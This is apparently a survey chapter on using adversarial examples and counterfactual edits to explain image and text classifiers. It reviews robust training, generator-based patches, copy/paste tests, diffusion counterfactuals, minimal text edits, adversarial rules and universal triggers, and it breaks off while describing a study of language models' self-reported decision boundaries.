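The judgements did help with training. Adding 448 pictures that an annotator marked as unchanged made almost no difference, but adding 1,331 raised the accuracy-robustness area by about 3%. On the X-rays, adding 46 such pictures raised the area from 0.00057 to 0.00095, while adding 46 chosen regardless of their annotations lowered it to 0.00049. The X-ray test set had only 48 images, so the size of this gain is uncertain.

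### Why robust models have readable gradients

Researchers call the effect "perceptually aligned gradients", meaning that the directions in which a robust model's scores change look meaningful to people. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, propose an explanation that treats realistic images, a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixel values, as a thin surface called a manifold. Some changes to an image move along this surface to another realistic image, and others leave it. An ordinary network can be very sensitive to changes that leave the surface, because its training data contain no examples there.

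A model with two pixels is enough to show how this works. Suppose the two pixels are equal in every real image, so that the surface is the line *a* = *b*. One model computes the score *a* + *b* and another computes 3*a* − *b*. Both give a score of 2*a* to every real image, so no test on real images can tell them apart. For the image (2, 2), where both scores are 4, the smallest L2 changes that bring the score to zero are very different:

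| Score | Smallest change | Point reached | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | (−2, −2) | (0, 0) | 2.83 |
| 3*a* − *b* | (−1.2, +0.4) | (0.8, 2.4) | 1.26 |

The change for *a* + *b* keeps the pixels equal, so the result looks like a real image. The change for 3*a* − *b* makes them unequal, which people would see as noise. A penalty on the squared gradient is 1 + 1 = 2 for the first model and 9 + 1 = 10 for the second, so training with the penalty favours *a* + *b*. The penalty applies equally to all directions, but the model needs some sensitivity along the surface to classify real images and can lose its sensitivity in other directions without classifying them any worse.

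Srinivas and colleagues prove that, for very small random noise, a network is insensitive to changes that move an input off the surface if and only if its gradients lie along the surface. They don't prove that robust training always produces such a network, but they tested this on CIFAR-10 with several training methods. As the methods grew stronger, the networks first became less sensitive to changes off the surface, while their sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. With still stronger training, the networks also became less sensitive along the surface, and their accuracy fell steeply.

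Srinivas and colleagues measured how meaningful each classifier's gradients looked by comparing them with the output of a type of image generator that can indicate how to make a noisy image more realistic. They scored the resemblance with a standard measure of visual similarity, which is itself based on a neural network. As robustness increased, similarity rose, peaked at a moderate level of robustness, and then declined.

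In one experiment, the letter "A" was added to each picture of a digit as an irrelevant distraction. Compared with a standard network, a robust one reacted much less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. This suggests that robust training also shifts sensitivity towards the parts of a picture that matter for the task.

The decline at high robustness seems to conflict with the ImageNet results of Woods and colleagues, who found that explanations became simpler and more coherent as they strengthened the penalty, even in networks with about 22% accuracy. Both observations could be right, because a simple picture can be easy to read without resembling a real photograph. Neither study measured how well readers understood the pictures.

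The generator contains no information about the classifier, so a gradient that closely matches the generator's shows what realistic images of the class look like, which people mostly know already. Someone trying to predict a particular model may learn most from the places where its gradients differ from the generator's, such as the water around the sharks. Srinivas and colleagues also note that judging explanations by their looks has led to methods whose striking pictures do not depend on the model's behaviour.

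### The accuracy cost

Tsipras and colleagues use an artificial task to show that robustness can require giving up accuracy. The label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. The task also has many weak features, say 10,000, each averaging 0.03 times the label with a standard deviation of 1. A single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all 10,000 has the right sign more than 99% of the time. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.06 against the label reverses that average, and a classifier that relies on it is then wrong more than 99% of the time. The same shift can't reverse the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

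"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" proves that, in a task with one strong feature and many weak ones, any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on normal inputs has at most 19% accuracy under attack. More training data would not help, because the weak features do carry information about the label.

The two-pixel model loses no accuracy, because the sensitivity it gives up was useless on real images. Real photographs probably involve both cases, which would explain the pattern that Woods and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. A mild gradient penalty tripled the area of a standard network, from 0.0013 to 0.0039, and left its accuracy at 92.4%. A much stronger penalty lowered accuracy to 84.5%, and many of the perturbations still looked like random noise. They looked like deliberate changes only under an even stronger penalty, which lowered accuracy to 56.5%. Other improvements recovered some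 of the lost accuracy, and a wider network reached 82.5% with a larger area than any of these three networks.

Other comparisons also show a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet models and found that the more accurate ones were generally easier to fool. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, cites evidence that adversarial training can widen the differences in accuracy between classes or groups. All these figures depend on the network, the data and the attack, and those from 2018 and 2019 should not be taken as current estimates of the trade-off.

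### The model that people actually use

Explanations of a robust network don't necessarily apply to the more accurate network that an organisation may be using. On CIFAR-10, the standard network of Woods and colleagues classifies 92.2% of test images correctly and their most robust one 68.4%, so the two must disagree on at least 23.8%. Someone who knew the robust network perfectly and expected the standard one to give the same answers would therefore predict the standard network's answer correctly for at most 76.2% of images, compared with 92.2% for someone who had never seen an explanation and always named the correct class.

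Using the robust network itself makes sense if attacks are likely, because the network with both methods is more accurate than the one with adversarial training alone once perturbations reach about 0.01, a size that is practically invisible. Without attackers, few organisations would accept so many extra errors in exchange for clearer explanations.

Another reply is to treat the robust network as a source of hypotheses about the standard one. If its explanations suggest that water counts as evidence for sharks, a researcher can add water to photographs and run the standard network on them. The two networks may share the association because they learned from the same photographs, but the evidence would have to come from the test on the standard network.

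### Training for plausible explanations

Some researchers now train models directly for plausible explanations, on tabular data as well as images. The bachelor's thesis *Are Neural Networks Robust to Gradient-Based Adversaries Also More Explainable?* (Senthilkumar, 2024) first tested whether adversarial training is enough. It measured plausibility by the average distance between a counterfactual and the nearest real examples of the target class. On handwritten digits, robust networks gave more plausible counterfactuals than a standard one, and those trained against stronger attacks did better still. On tabular data about Californian housing, the improvement appeared only near the decision boundary. Further into the target class, adversarial training seemed to move the model's representation of a typical example away from the real data.

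The counterfactual training of Altmeyer and colleagues, from January 2026, aims at plausibility more directly. It searches for counterfactuals during training and compares the finished ones with real examples of the target class. The method penalizes the model if it rates the counterfactuals as more typical of the class than the real examples. Altmeyer and colleagues report that the method reduced the implausibility of counterfactuals by up to 90% and made the models more robust.

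The method can also protect features that a person cannot change. In an example with a loan model that uses debt and age, ordinary training makes the model about equally sensitive to both. When age is protected, counterfactual training tilts the decision boundary so that the model depends more on debt. In tests with protected features, the changes needed to reach the desired answer became 19% smaller on average. The advice is easier to follow because the model has changed, so some applicants may get a different decision.

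## Searching only among changes a person can name

Robust training makes perturbations readable by changing the model, so the explanations may not apply to the model people use. The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and restrict the search to changes a person could recognise, such as adding an object to a scene or making a face frown, rather than letting it adjust pixels freely.

### Patches from an image generator

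An image generator is a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. Altering the values in one of its inner layers changes shapes, colours and textures instead of separate pixels. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) use this to make feature-level adversaries, which are adversarial changes built from features a person can see and describe. They compare these adversaries to the eye-like spots on a ringlet butterfly's wings, which startle predators from many angles and against many backgrounds.

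Their most successful method works as follows:

1. A generator called BigGAN produces a small square picture, the patch.
2. The search pastes the patch at random positions into many photographs, with random blurring, rotation and colour changes. It covers one sixteenth of each photograph.
3. The classifier under study labels the photographs, and the search measures the loss for a chosen wrong class, such as "fly".
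4. The search adjusts the generator's internal values to lower that loss, then repeats the process with other photographs.

The classifier's weights never change. Because the search has no control over the photograph or the position, it has to find a patch that works in many settings, whereas an ordinary adversarial example may work for only one input. The full quantity that it minimises is

(loss for the target class) + λ₁ · roughness + λ₂ · fakeness + λ₃ · indecision − λ₄ · (loss for calling the patch itself the target class)

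Roughness adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so penalising it discourages static. Fakeness comes from a second network trained to tell generated pictures from real ones. Indecision is high when a classifier that sees only the patch spreads its probability over many classes, so this term pushes the patch to look like some particular thing. The last term pushes the patch away from the target class. Without it, a search towards "fly" could produce a picture of a fly, which would teach a viewer very little. Casper and colleagues call patches made with the last three terms "disguised", although they are meant to teach people about the model rather than fool them.

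Disguised patches sometimes still resemble their target class. One patch aimed at "pufferfish" clearly shows a crane at full size, but it also has some of a pufferfish's colouring and pattern, which may be more noticeable when the patch is shrunk to fit into a photograph.

The patches also work when printed. Casper and colleagues made 100 disguised patches, printed the ten most effective, and photographed each beside nine objects, such as a banana and a backpack. The classifier's confidence in the target class averaged 31% but varied widely. Ordinary photographs of the target class, used as digital patches, produced an average confidence of 0.24%.

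### Testing a reading with a traffic light

Casper and colleagues searched for patches that make a classifier label bees as flies. A pixel-level search produced fine patterns with no recognisable objects, while a search using an image generator produced patches with coloured circles. A viewer might conclude from the circles that the classifier labels a bee as a fly when coloured circles are nearby.

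That conclusion could be wrong even though the patches work, because the classifier might be responding to a faint texture that the generator produced along with the circles. To check this, Casper and colleagues pasted a photograph of a traffic light, a natural object with coloured circles, into a picture of a bee. The classifier had labelled the original picture "bee" with 55% confidence, and it labelled the new one "fly" with 97% confidence.

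This is called a copy/paste attack. It turns a person's interpretation of a picture into a testable prediction, because the traffic light did not come from the generator and no search adjusted its pixels.

The test supports the rule that coloured circles push the classifier towards "fly" when combined with a bee, not the broader rule that coloured circles look like flies. When the search started from photographs of traffic lights instead of bees, the patches that pushed them towards "fly" looked different. In a later paper from the same group, pasting natural pictures into traffic-light photographs also failed to make the classifier answer "fly". Another common method generates pictures that maximise the score for "fly" without a starting photograph, and its pictures showed little sign of traffic lights. The patches also suggested that a blue object could make an Indian elephant look like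 an African one to the classifier, but this other method gave no hint of that.

For most of the attacks, the researchers tried up to ten natural pictures, and they display the six of 50 source photographs on which the chosen picture most raised the classifier's confidence in the target class. The results therefore show that the combination can fool the classifier, but not how often traffic lights in general would. They also don't show whether the lamps' shape, their colours or the dark casing matters most. Pasting in plain coloured discs, an unlit traffic light and an unrelated object of the same size would help separate these possibilities.

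### Replacing synthetic patches with natural ones

In the bee experiment, a person had to look at the patches, guess what they resembled and find a photograph to match. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automate these steps with a method called SNAFUE. It uses the classifier's own internal representation, the list of values in the layer just before its output, to find natural pictures that resemble the synthetic patches:

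1. It makes 30 synthetic patches for a pair of classes and keeps the ten most effective.
2. It runs these ten and 265,457 candidate pictures, nearly all of them natural, through the classifier and records the internal values for each.
3. It selects the 300 candidates whose values point in the most similar direction to those of a synthetic patch. It leaves out any candidate for which the target is among the classifier's ten most likely classes.
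4. It pastes each of the 300 into 50 photographs of the source class and keeps the ten that most raise the classifier's confidence in the target.

A person sees only the final ten pictures and looks for what they have in common. The pictures that change the classifier's answer from "envelope" to "carton" show cats. Pictures of young children make it label a tandem bicycle "tricycle". Casper and colleagues attribute these two mistakes to biases in the training photographs. Other results seem to reflect how this classifier represents images. For example, black-and-white birds push its answer towards "killer whale", and red or orange cars push it towards "fiddler crab".

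SNAFUE found successful natural patches for all nine copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that the researchers knew of. A larger search paired each of 1,000 classes with the five that the classifier most often confused it with. A patch's success rate was the share of photographs that the classifier labelled as the target class with the patch, minus the share it labelled that way without the patch. Of the 50,000 natural patches, 6.9% had a success rate of at least 50%, compared with 10.4% of control patches cut from photographs of the target class. SNAFUE's patches therefore reached that rate about two thirds as often as the control patches, even though the method excludes pictures that the classifier associates strongly with the target.

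The method did much worse when the classes had little in common. In 100 searches from clothing to traffic-related classes, only one of 1,000 natural patches reached a 50% success rate, although the synthetic patches usually did. Perhaps no natural object has the synthetic patch's effect, or perhaps the candidate collection lacked one that does. Either way, a description of the synthetic patch would have been a poor way to predict the classifier's mistakes on real scenes.

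Natural pictures can be ambiguous too. The patches that make a redbone look like a vizsla (both are brown dogs) contain brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and it is unclear which of these matters. Other sets of patches have no obvious common theme. Some contain something close to the target, such as African elephants in patches that push hippopotamuses towards the label "Indian elephant".

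Casper and colleagues also tried to automate the description, using one AI model to caption the patches and another to summarise the captions. The summaries correctly named cats and children. For the other sets, they left out the detail that probably mattered, reporting "birds" without mentioning black and white, or "vehicles" without mentioning red. These experiments measure the effect on the classifier. A separate survey of 1,000 people tested whether such tools help users find planted flaws.

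### Passing an attack through a diffusion model

Patches add something to a picture, but researchers often use diffusion models to change what is already there, such as a facial expression. These image generators learn to remove noise from pictures in many small steps, and the cleaned-up pictures tend to resemble their training images.

*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) presents ACE, a method that uses a diffusion model as a filter. ACE adds a moderate amount of noise to the input, removes it with the diffusion model, and passes the cleaned image to the classifier. It then traces the gradient for the desired answer back through the classifier and all the cleaning steps to the original pixels, and an ordinary adversarial attack uses that gradient to change the input. After 50 rounds, the changes are usually visible and meaningful because the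 filter removes the fine patterns an attack would otherwise rely on.

The two-pixel model from the discussion of robust training shows why this works. In every real image the two pixels are equal, and the model's score is 3*a* − *b*. If a perfect filter replaces both pixels with their average, *m*, the classifier computes 3*m* − *m* = 2*m* = *a* + *b*, the score that robust training favoured. The search therefore changes both pixels equally and reaches a realistic image without retraining the model.

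A diffusion model used as a filter may alter things that have nothing to do with the answer. Jeanneret and colleagues found that it could change someone's hairstyle while the search was changing the smile. ACE therefore has a second stage, which marks the areas where the edited picture differs most from the original, restores the original everywhere else, and uses the diffusion model to blend the two. The marked areas also show a viewer where to look.

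For a classifier that decides from street scenes whether a car should drive on or slow down, ACE added the colours of traffic lights to buildings. For face classifiers, its changes suggested that the models associate frowning with "old", and high cheekbones and red cheeks with "smiling". Jeanneret and colleagues tested both ideas with a camera. The predicted age class of one person changed from young to old when they frowned, and the classifier labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones as smiling. Red make-up increased its confidence. These tests resemble the one with the traffic light, but they involve very few people and cannot show how general either association is.

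ACE was less reliable on ImageNet. It switched the classifier's answer between zebra and sorrel horse in 47% or 81% of attempts, depending on the distance measure, compared with at least 95% on the face and street classifiers. Some edits to zebra images added a stable-like background as well as a brown coat. Jeanneret and colleagues note that ImageNet classifiers also use context, which makes a single target class hard to reach with a small edit.

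### Borrowing a direction from a robust model

In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) use the classifier during the cleaning process. They add noise to a photograph, stopping halfway through a 200-step process, and the diffusion model then removes it. At each step of the removal, they push the picture towards the target class and back towards the original.

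With an ordinary classifier, this produced tiny changes much like those in a standard adversarial example, despite the diffusion model. Their remedy adds a second, robust classifier. At each step, the method calculates the direction in which each classifier's confidence in the target class rises fastest. If the two directions are more than 30° apart, it uses the direction closest to the robust classifier's that is within 30° of the ordinary classifier's. They call this cone projection, because all directions within 30° of a given one form a cone.

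Suppose the two-pixel model 3*a* − *b* is the ordinary classifier and *a* + *b* is the robust one. Their gradients, (3, −1) and (1, 1), are about 63° apart. Cone projection gives the direction (0.98, 0.20). Both pixels now increase, though not equally, and the ordinary model's score still rises at 87% of its fastest rate. This percentage is the same whenever the method has to project, because it is the cosine of 30°.

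Augustin and colleagues found that cone angles of 15° or less often produced no features of the target class, while angles of 30° or more produced them in every picture shown. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) also tested the method without the robust classifier and concluded that cone projection is critical for preventing mere adversarial examples. But if recognisable features appear only when the robust classifier contributes, they may reflect that classifier instead of the one under study.

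Augustin and colleagues combined three ordinary classifiers with three different robust helpers on two photographs. Changing the helper altered the pictures about as much as changing the random noise did. This suggests that the choice of helper matters little, but the helpers might all contribute the same features. A more persuasive result shows that the classifier under study does affect what appears. Explanations of a robust classifier for "white shark" and "tench" contained features that did not belong to the fish, while those of two ordinary classifiers contained them only in some cases.

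They also asked 20 machine-learning researchers to judge 44 sets of edited photographs. Participants found meaningful features of the target class in 62.0% of the pictures made with the diffusion method, compared with 48.4% for a direct attack on the same classifier and 38.7% for another diffusion method. But that classifier was already robust, so the study did not test cone projection. Participants judged only how the pictures looked and did not predict the classifier's answers.

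### Newer diffusion methods

Several later methods are meant to make the changes more precise. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (2024) allows changes only within a region chosen in advance, so a user can test, for example, whether altering the mouth alone can change the classifier's prediction. *MaskDiME* (2026) instead uses the classifier's gradients to choose and update the region during the search. *DocVCE* (2025) applies diffusion counterfactuals to document images and describes gradient consensus, another way to filter out adversarial gradients.

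The early method DiME uses the classifier's gradients to steer a full cleaning process. Its faster successor, FastDiME, estimates the clean picture in one step, but *FiRe* (2026) points out that errors in this estimate can make the gradients unstable.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets users switch named concepts on or off while the system generates a picture. The method changes only the most relevant regions, and on face photographs it changes the classifier's answer at least as often as earlier methods. It comes closest to searching only among changes people can name. The explanation also depends on which concepts are listed, because a flaw that involves none of them will be hard to find.

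In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) argue that better pictures are not enough to explain a classifier. They first train a copy of the classifier to give the same answers with scores that change more smoothly. They then use this copy and a diffusion model to alter an image until the original classifier's answer changes. To find a second explanation, they block the changes made in the first. For a smiling face, this produced two routes to "not smiling", one that covered the smile with heavy make-up and one that outlined the face in black without touching the smile.

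### What the generator adds or hides

All these methods depend on a generator, whose training data and biases affect which changes can appear. After perfect filtering, the two-pixel models 3*a* − *b* and *a* + *b* produce exactly the same explanation, although the first is much easier to fool. A generator can also add changes that the classifier ignores, as when ACE's filter altered hairstyles.

One way to test the generator's influence is to keep it fixed and change the classifier. Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues, in *CDeepEx*, searched a generator's input values for the smallest change that makes two classes equally likely and all others less likely. They trained classifiers that recognised 0%, 30%, 60% and 99% of handwritten 8s, and used the same generator to explain why each classifier did not label a digit an 8. As accuracy rose, the suggested changes looked more like those needed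 to turn the digit into an 8. If the changes had depended only on the generator, they would have stayed the same.

The opposite test changes the generator. Feghahati and colleagues explained a face classifier with a generator trained on a different collection of faces. The explanations remained consistent, except that the generator added a faint oval frame that came from the new collection.

Their explanations suggested that this classifier, meant to recognise hair colour, relied on eye colour. To check, they manually brightened the eyes in an image of a dark-haired woman. The probability of "blonde" moved in the direction they had predicted, whereas a competing method had predicted the opposite. But in the plotted results it stayed between about 4% and 8%, while "dark-haired" stayed above 90%. The test supports the claim that eye colour has some influence, but not the stronger claim that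 the classifier detects eye colour instead of hair colour.

### Realistic changes that work for hidden reasons

A realistic edit may still change the classifier's answer through a pattern the viewer doesn't notice. Bender and colleagues test for this by retraining the classifier from different random starting weights and checking whether the same edit changes the retrained copy's answer. If it doesn't, the edit probably worked because of a quirk in the original weights. The table gives the percentage of successful edits that also changed the retrained copy's answer, with their own method labeled "SCE".

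| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 98.0 | 91.0 | 78.0 | 92.6 |
| Blond hair | 80.4 | 64.1 | 52.3 | 97.8 |
| Smiling, with a planted copyright mark | 55.9 | 12.4 | 14.8 | 100.0 |
| Tissue samples, with the hospital as a misleading clue | 29.2 | 44.6 | 60.0 | 100.0 |

With the copyright mark, DiME changed the original classifier's answer in 88.5% of attempts, but only about one in eight of those edits worked on the copy. A person who trusted the visible change in the others would probably have learned a false rule. The comparison may favour SCE, because SCE searches on one trained copy and the test uses another. A failed transfer suggests that the visible feature may not be the cause, which a copy/paste test can check directly. It doesn't prove that the edit misrepresents the original classifier, since the quirk the edit relies on is a real property of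 that classifier.

### Failures that the search cannot reach

Researchers can estimate what a method misses by planting a flaw and checking whether the explanations reveal it. Feghahati and colleagues added a small grey square to the corner of every training picture of an 8. The resulting classifier recognised only 5% of 8s without the square, and when they added the square to other digits, it classified 77% of them as 8s. Their explanations correctly showed that adding a square would produce the answer "8". The paper doesn't make clear whether the generator's training pictures also included such squares, which matters because a generator trained only on normal digits would be unlikely to produce one.

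Bender and colleagues planted a copyright mark that tended to appear on pictures of smiling people. They then simulated a user with perfect knowledge, who used the explanations to correct the training data, and retrained the classifier. Retraining removed 69.6% of the classifier's errors with SCE's explanations, 37.8% with ACE's, and 3.0% with DiME's. Explanations can therefore contain enough information to repair a flaw, but a real user might not recognise the problem as reliably as the simulated one.

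Planted flaws test only for the kinds of failure that researchers thought to plant. Running an unrestricted attack alongside the restricted search gives a broader warning. In the two-pixel example, the filtered attack needs a change more than twice as large as the unrestricted one. A large gap like this means the model is sensitive to changes the generator cannot produce, but it does not show what those changes are.

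## Adversarial explanations for text classifiers and language models

An image's pixels can change in brightness too slightly for anyone to notice. The smallest possible edit to a text adds, removes or replaces a character or a word, and a reader who compares the two versions will see it. It is harder to judge whether the edit has preserved the meaning, and with it the right answer.

A small enough perturbation to a photograph generally preserves what it shows, but a small edit to a text can change its meaning. The usual measure of distance between two texts is edit distance, which here is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. Adding one word to "It is great for kids" gives "It is not great for kids", which reverses the meaning. Replacing "color" with "colour" in "What color is the tray?" is also a one-word edit, but it doesn't affect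 the meaning. Since both edits have a distance of 1, someone has to read them to tell whether the meaning has changed.

The idea of a boundary also has to be adjusted for text, because no sentence lies halfway between two neighbouring sentences. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) treat the boundary as a division of all possible inputs by label. Near a given sentence, the boundary consists of similar sentences and their labels.

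### The smallest edit that flips a label

A film review praises the "outstanding acting abilities" of the cast and ends with the rating 7/10. A classifier labels it positive. If the rating becomes 4/10 and every other word stays the same, the label becomes negative. The example comes from Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, whose method searches for small, fluent edits that change a classifier's answer:

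1. It trains an editor, a language model that fills gaps in a text, to choose words that suit a given label.
2. It blanks out the words in the review to which the classifier is most sensitive, and the editor writes 15 versions that suit the opposite label.
3. It runs the classifier on each version, trying larger and smaller gaps to find out how little of the text needs to change. It stops when the label flips.

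The search flipped the label of every one of 5,000 film reviews, changing 17% of the words on average. On multiple-choice reading questions, it succeeded in 92% to 95% of cases and changed about a third of the words.

The edited rating suggests that the classifier relies on scores more than on what the reviewer wrote. To check, Ross and colleagues examined the 902 edits that changed at most 5% of a review. Edits towards "negative" removed "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10" far more often than their frequency would predict, and edits towards "positive" removed "4/10". Ratings therefore matter in many reviews. But selecting the smallest edits favours reviews in which a single token decides the label, so the analysis can't show how much the classifier uses ratings in general. Swapping the ratings in a random sample of reviews would show that.

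Readers may also disagree about whether the 4/10 edit exposes a mistake, even though they can all see what changed. Those who think the review is still full of praise will call the new label wrong and so consider the edit an adversarial example, while those who treat the reviewer's own score as decisive will call the label right.

People who edit reviews by hand tend to change different words than the search does. For 76 reviews, Ross and colleagues compared the search's edits with ones that people had written to reverse the review's meaning. The search changed 18% of the words and people changed 15%, but the search changed only about 30% of the words that people did. It selected words by their effect on the classifier rather than on the review's meaning.

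A search that stops when the classifier's answer flips doesn't reveal edits that should have changed the answer but didn't. Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021), in *Polyjuice*, trained a language model to write varied edits without consulting any classifier. A user can specify the type of change, such as a negation or a deletion, and where it should occur. In their example, a classifier rates "It is great for kids" as positive, and also "It is great for no one" and "It is scary for kids". To predict a model's answers, a person needs to know about these failures as well as the ones adversarial examples reveal, in which the model reacts to a change that doesn't matter.

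Contrast sets test systematically for that second kind of failure. Gardner and colleagues asked experts to edit test examples slightly so that the right answer changed, without looking at any model's output. For example, a true caption about two dogs in a picture becomes false when "two" becomes "three". Gardner and colleagues call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of contrast sets. In the notation of Chen, Feng and colleagues, contrast sets map the true labelling *f* and measure how well the model *g* matches it.

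Wu and colleagues built similar sets from their generated edits and had crowd workers label them. The best sentiment classifier they tested was right on 93.8% of the original sentences and 84.9% of the edited ones. On a task about the logical relation between two sentences, accuracy fell from 91.6% to 72.3%. A low score proves that the model's boundary is wrong near those sentences, but a high score is much weaker evidence that the boundary is right because, as Gardner and colleagues point out, nobody can label every sentence near the original.

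### Rules that generalise many flips

An adversarial example that flips a classifier's prediction on one review doesn't show which other reviews would flip. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) automatically turn individual adversarial examples into search-and-replace rules and count how often each rule changes a correct answer to a wrong one. A survey, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), treats these rules as explanations by adversarial example.

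To test a model that answers questions about pictures, the method translates a question such as "What color is it?" into another language and back, which gives paraphrases such as "Which color is it?" If the model's answer changes, the method derives several candidate rules from the pair, from the narrow "What color → Which color" to the broad "What → Which". It keeps only rules that preserve the meaning at least 90% of the time, so it discards the broad one, which also produces "Which is he doing?" From the remaining rules, it selects a short list that together cause as many errors as possible, and a person decides which of them leave the meaning unchanged.

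One surviving rule, which replaces "What" with "Which" before any noun, made 3.9% of the model's correct answers wrong. For example, the model answered "gray" to a "What" question about the colour of a jet, but "white" to the "Which" version. This happened because every question in the training data began with "What", "Where", "When", "Who", "Why" or "How". Replacing "color" with "colour" made 2.2% of correct answers wrong. In a sentiment classifier, replacing "movie" with "film" made 2% of correct predictions wrong.

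Ribeiro and colleagues first tested whether people could find such paraphrases. They chose 100 correctly classified inputs for each of two tasks and gave each input to three crowd workers, who had ten attempts and saw immediately whether the model's answer changed. Other workers judged whether the paraphrases kept the original meaning. In a third condition, people chose from the method's five best candidates instead of writing their own.

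| Source of the paraphrase | Success on picture questions | Success on film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 34% | 25% |
| Method's top choice | 36% | 26% |
| Person chooses from the method's top five | 45% | 33% |

People and the method did about equally well alone but often succeeded on different inputs. People restructured whole sentences, while the method made small changes that people overlooked, such as replacing "men" with "males". Combining the two worked best because the method is good at finding changes that flip the prediction and people are good at noticing when the meaning has shifted.

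The second study involved 26 students, graduates and professors who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning or language processing. They wrote up to ten rules for each task and immediately saw how many errors each rule caused. They then reviewed 20 of the method's rules and kept those that preserved the meaning.

| | Picture questions | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers spoiled by the experts' own rules | 3.0% | 3.3% |
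| Correct answers spoiled by the method's rules that experts accepted | 14.2% | 10.9% |
| Both sets combined | 15.7% | 12.5% |
| Time spent writing rules | 16.9 minutes | 12.9 minutes |
| Time spent reviewing the method's rules | 10.1 minutes | 5.4 minutes |

The experts accepted an average of 17.3 of the 20 rules for film reviews but only 8.7 for picture questions, even though the method had already filtered out rules it scored as changing the meaning. One rejected rule replaced "on" with "in". Without human review, many reasonable responses to a different or ungrammatical question would have been counted as flaws.

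Ribeiro and colleagues also retrained both models on data altered with the most widely accepted rules. Before retraining, the rules made 12.6% of correct answers wrong in each task. Afterwards the figure was 1.4% for picture questions and 3.4% for film reviews, with no significant change in ordinary accuracy, so the weakness the rules described was evidently real and general.

This is strong evidence that the rules help people find errors, but the experts never had to predict a model's answer. A rule can be valuable for debugging and still be a poor guide to individual cases. Suppose the "Which" rule applies to a fifth of the questions that the model answers correctly. If applying it makes 3.9% of all correct answers wrong, then it changes about one in five of the answers it could affect. Someone who had learned the rule would still do best to predict that each answer stays the same, since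 most do and the rule doesn't identify the exceptions.

### A word that exposes a shortcut

Some flips are far more regular. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise, such as "A man is playing a guitar on stage", and a hypothesis, such as "A man is making music". It decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for single words that change the model's answer when added before any hypothesis.

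One such word is "nobody". Three models recognised about 90% of true entailments without it and at most 0.5% with it. With the word added, one of them labelled 99.4% of the entailment pairs "contradiction". The search used only two of the models, so the third model's failure suggests a cause common to all three, and the most obvious candidate is their training data.

Crowd workers had written the hypotheses in that data, and an easy way to contradict a picture of people doing something is to write that nobody is doing it. Wallace and colleagues measured such associations with pointwise mutual information, which divides how often a word and a label occur together by how often they would by chance, then takes the logarithm. If a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, but 90% of those containing a certain word are, the ratio before taking the logarithm is 2.7. "Nobody" was the word most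 strongly associated with "contradiction".

They then took words that the training data associates with contradiction and put them in front of true entailments. One model's accuracy fell to 2.3% with "no" and 1.5% with "tv". Like the test that pasted a real traffic light next to a bee, this one checks an interpretation with material that didn't come from an adversarial search.

Two other effects may contribute. "Nobody" is a negative word, and a person might hesitate over what "nobody a man is making music" means. Negation can't explain the effect of "championship", which isn't a negative word but lowered accuracy to below 1% in all three models. The models may also favour entailment when the hypothesis repeats words from the premise, and any added word that is missing from the premise reduces this overlap. Wallace and colleagues suspect this bias because their added words rarely changed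 other answers to "entailment". Adding neutral words, with no link to any label, would show how much of the fall in accuracy comes from reduced overlap.

Someone who learns that these models tend to answer "contradiction" when they see "nobody" can predict their answers to the altered pairs almost perfectly, but few people write sentences like the ones in those pairs. In ordinary hypotheses containing "nobody", "contradiction" is usually the right answer, so the shortcut would cause few visible errors. The informative cases are those where "contradiction" is wrong. For example, if the premise describes an empty street and the hypothesis is "Nobody is in the street", a model that relies on the shortcut should still answer "contradiction".

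A person can pass tests like this without identifying the whole rule. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024) uses altered inputs to tell similar rules apart. For example, an input containing "DOG" can show whether a rule about the word "dog" depends on capitalization. But a model that appears to respond only to the word "lizard" might also respond to an invented word that no tester would think to try.

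### Asking a language model for its own edit

A user can ask a language model what would have changed its answer instead of searching for such a change. If a model rates a patient as high-risk, for example, a doctor might ask what would have made the rating low, and the model might reply that a blood pressure of 110 instead of 135 would have been enough. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns et al., 2025) tests whether such replies are true.

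They used three tasks with so few possible inputs that they could map each model's boundary completely:

- **Income:** whether a person earns over $50,000, given age and education (1,920 combinations).
- **House prices:** whether a house costs over $1.5 million, given its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors (1,600 combinations).
- **Heart disease:** whether a patient has it, given age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol (1,936 combinations).

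Each of seven models classified every combination, then had to revise every input so that its own answer would change. Mayne and colleagues already had the model's answer to the revised input, so they could look up whether the edit worked. They could also find the closest input that would have worked, which is practically impossible for ordinary text.

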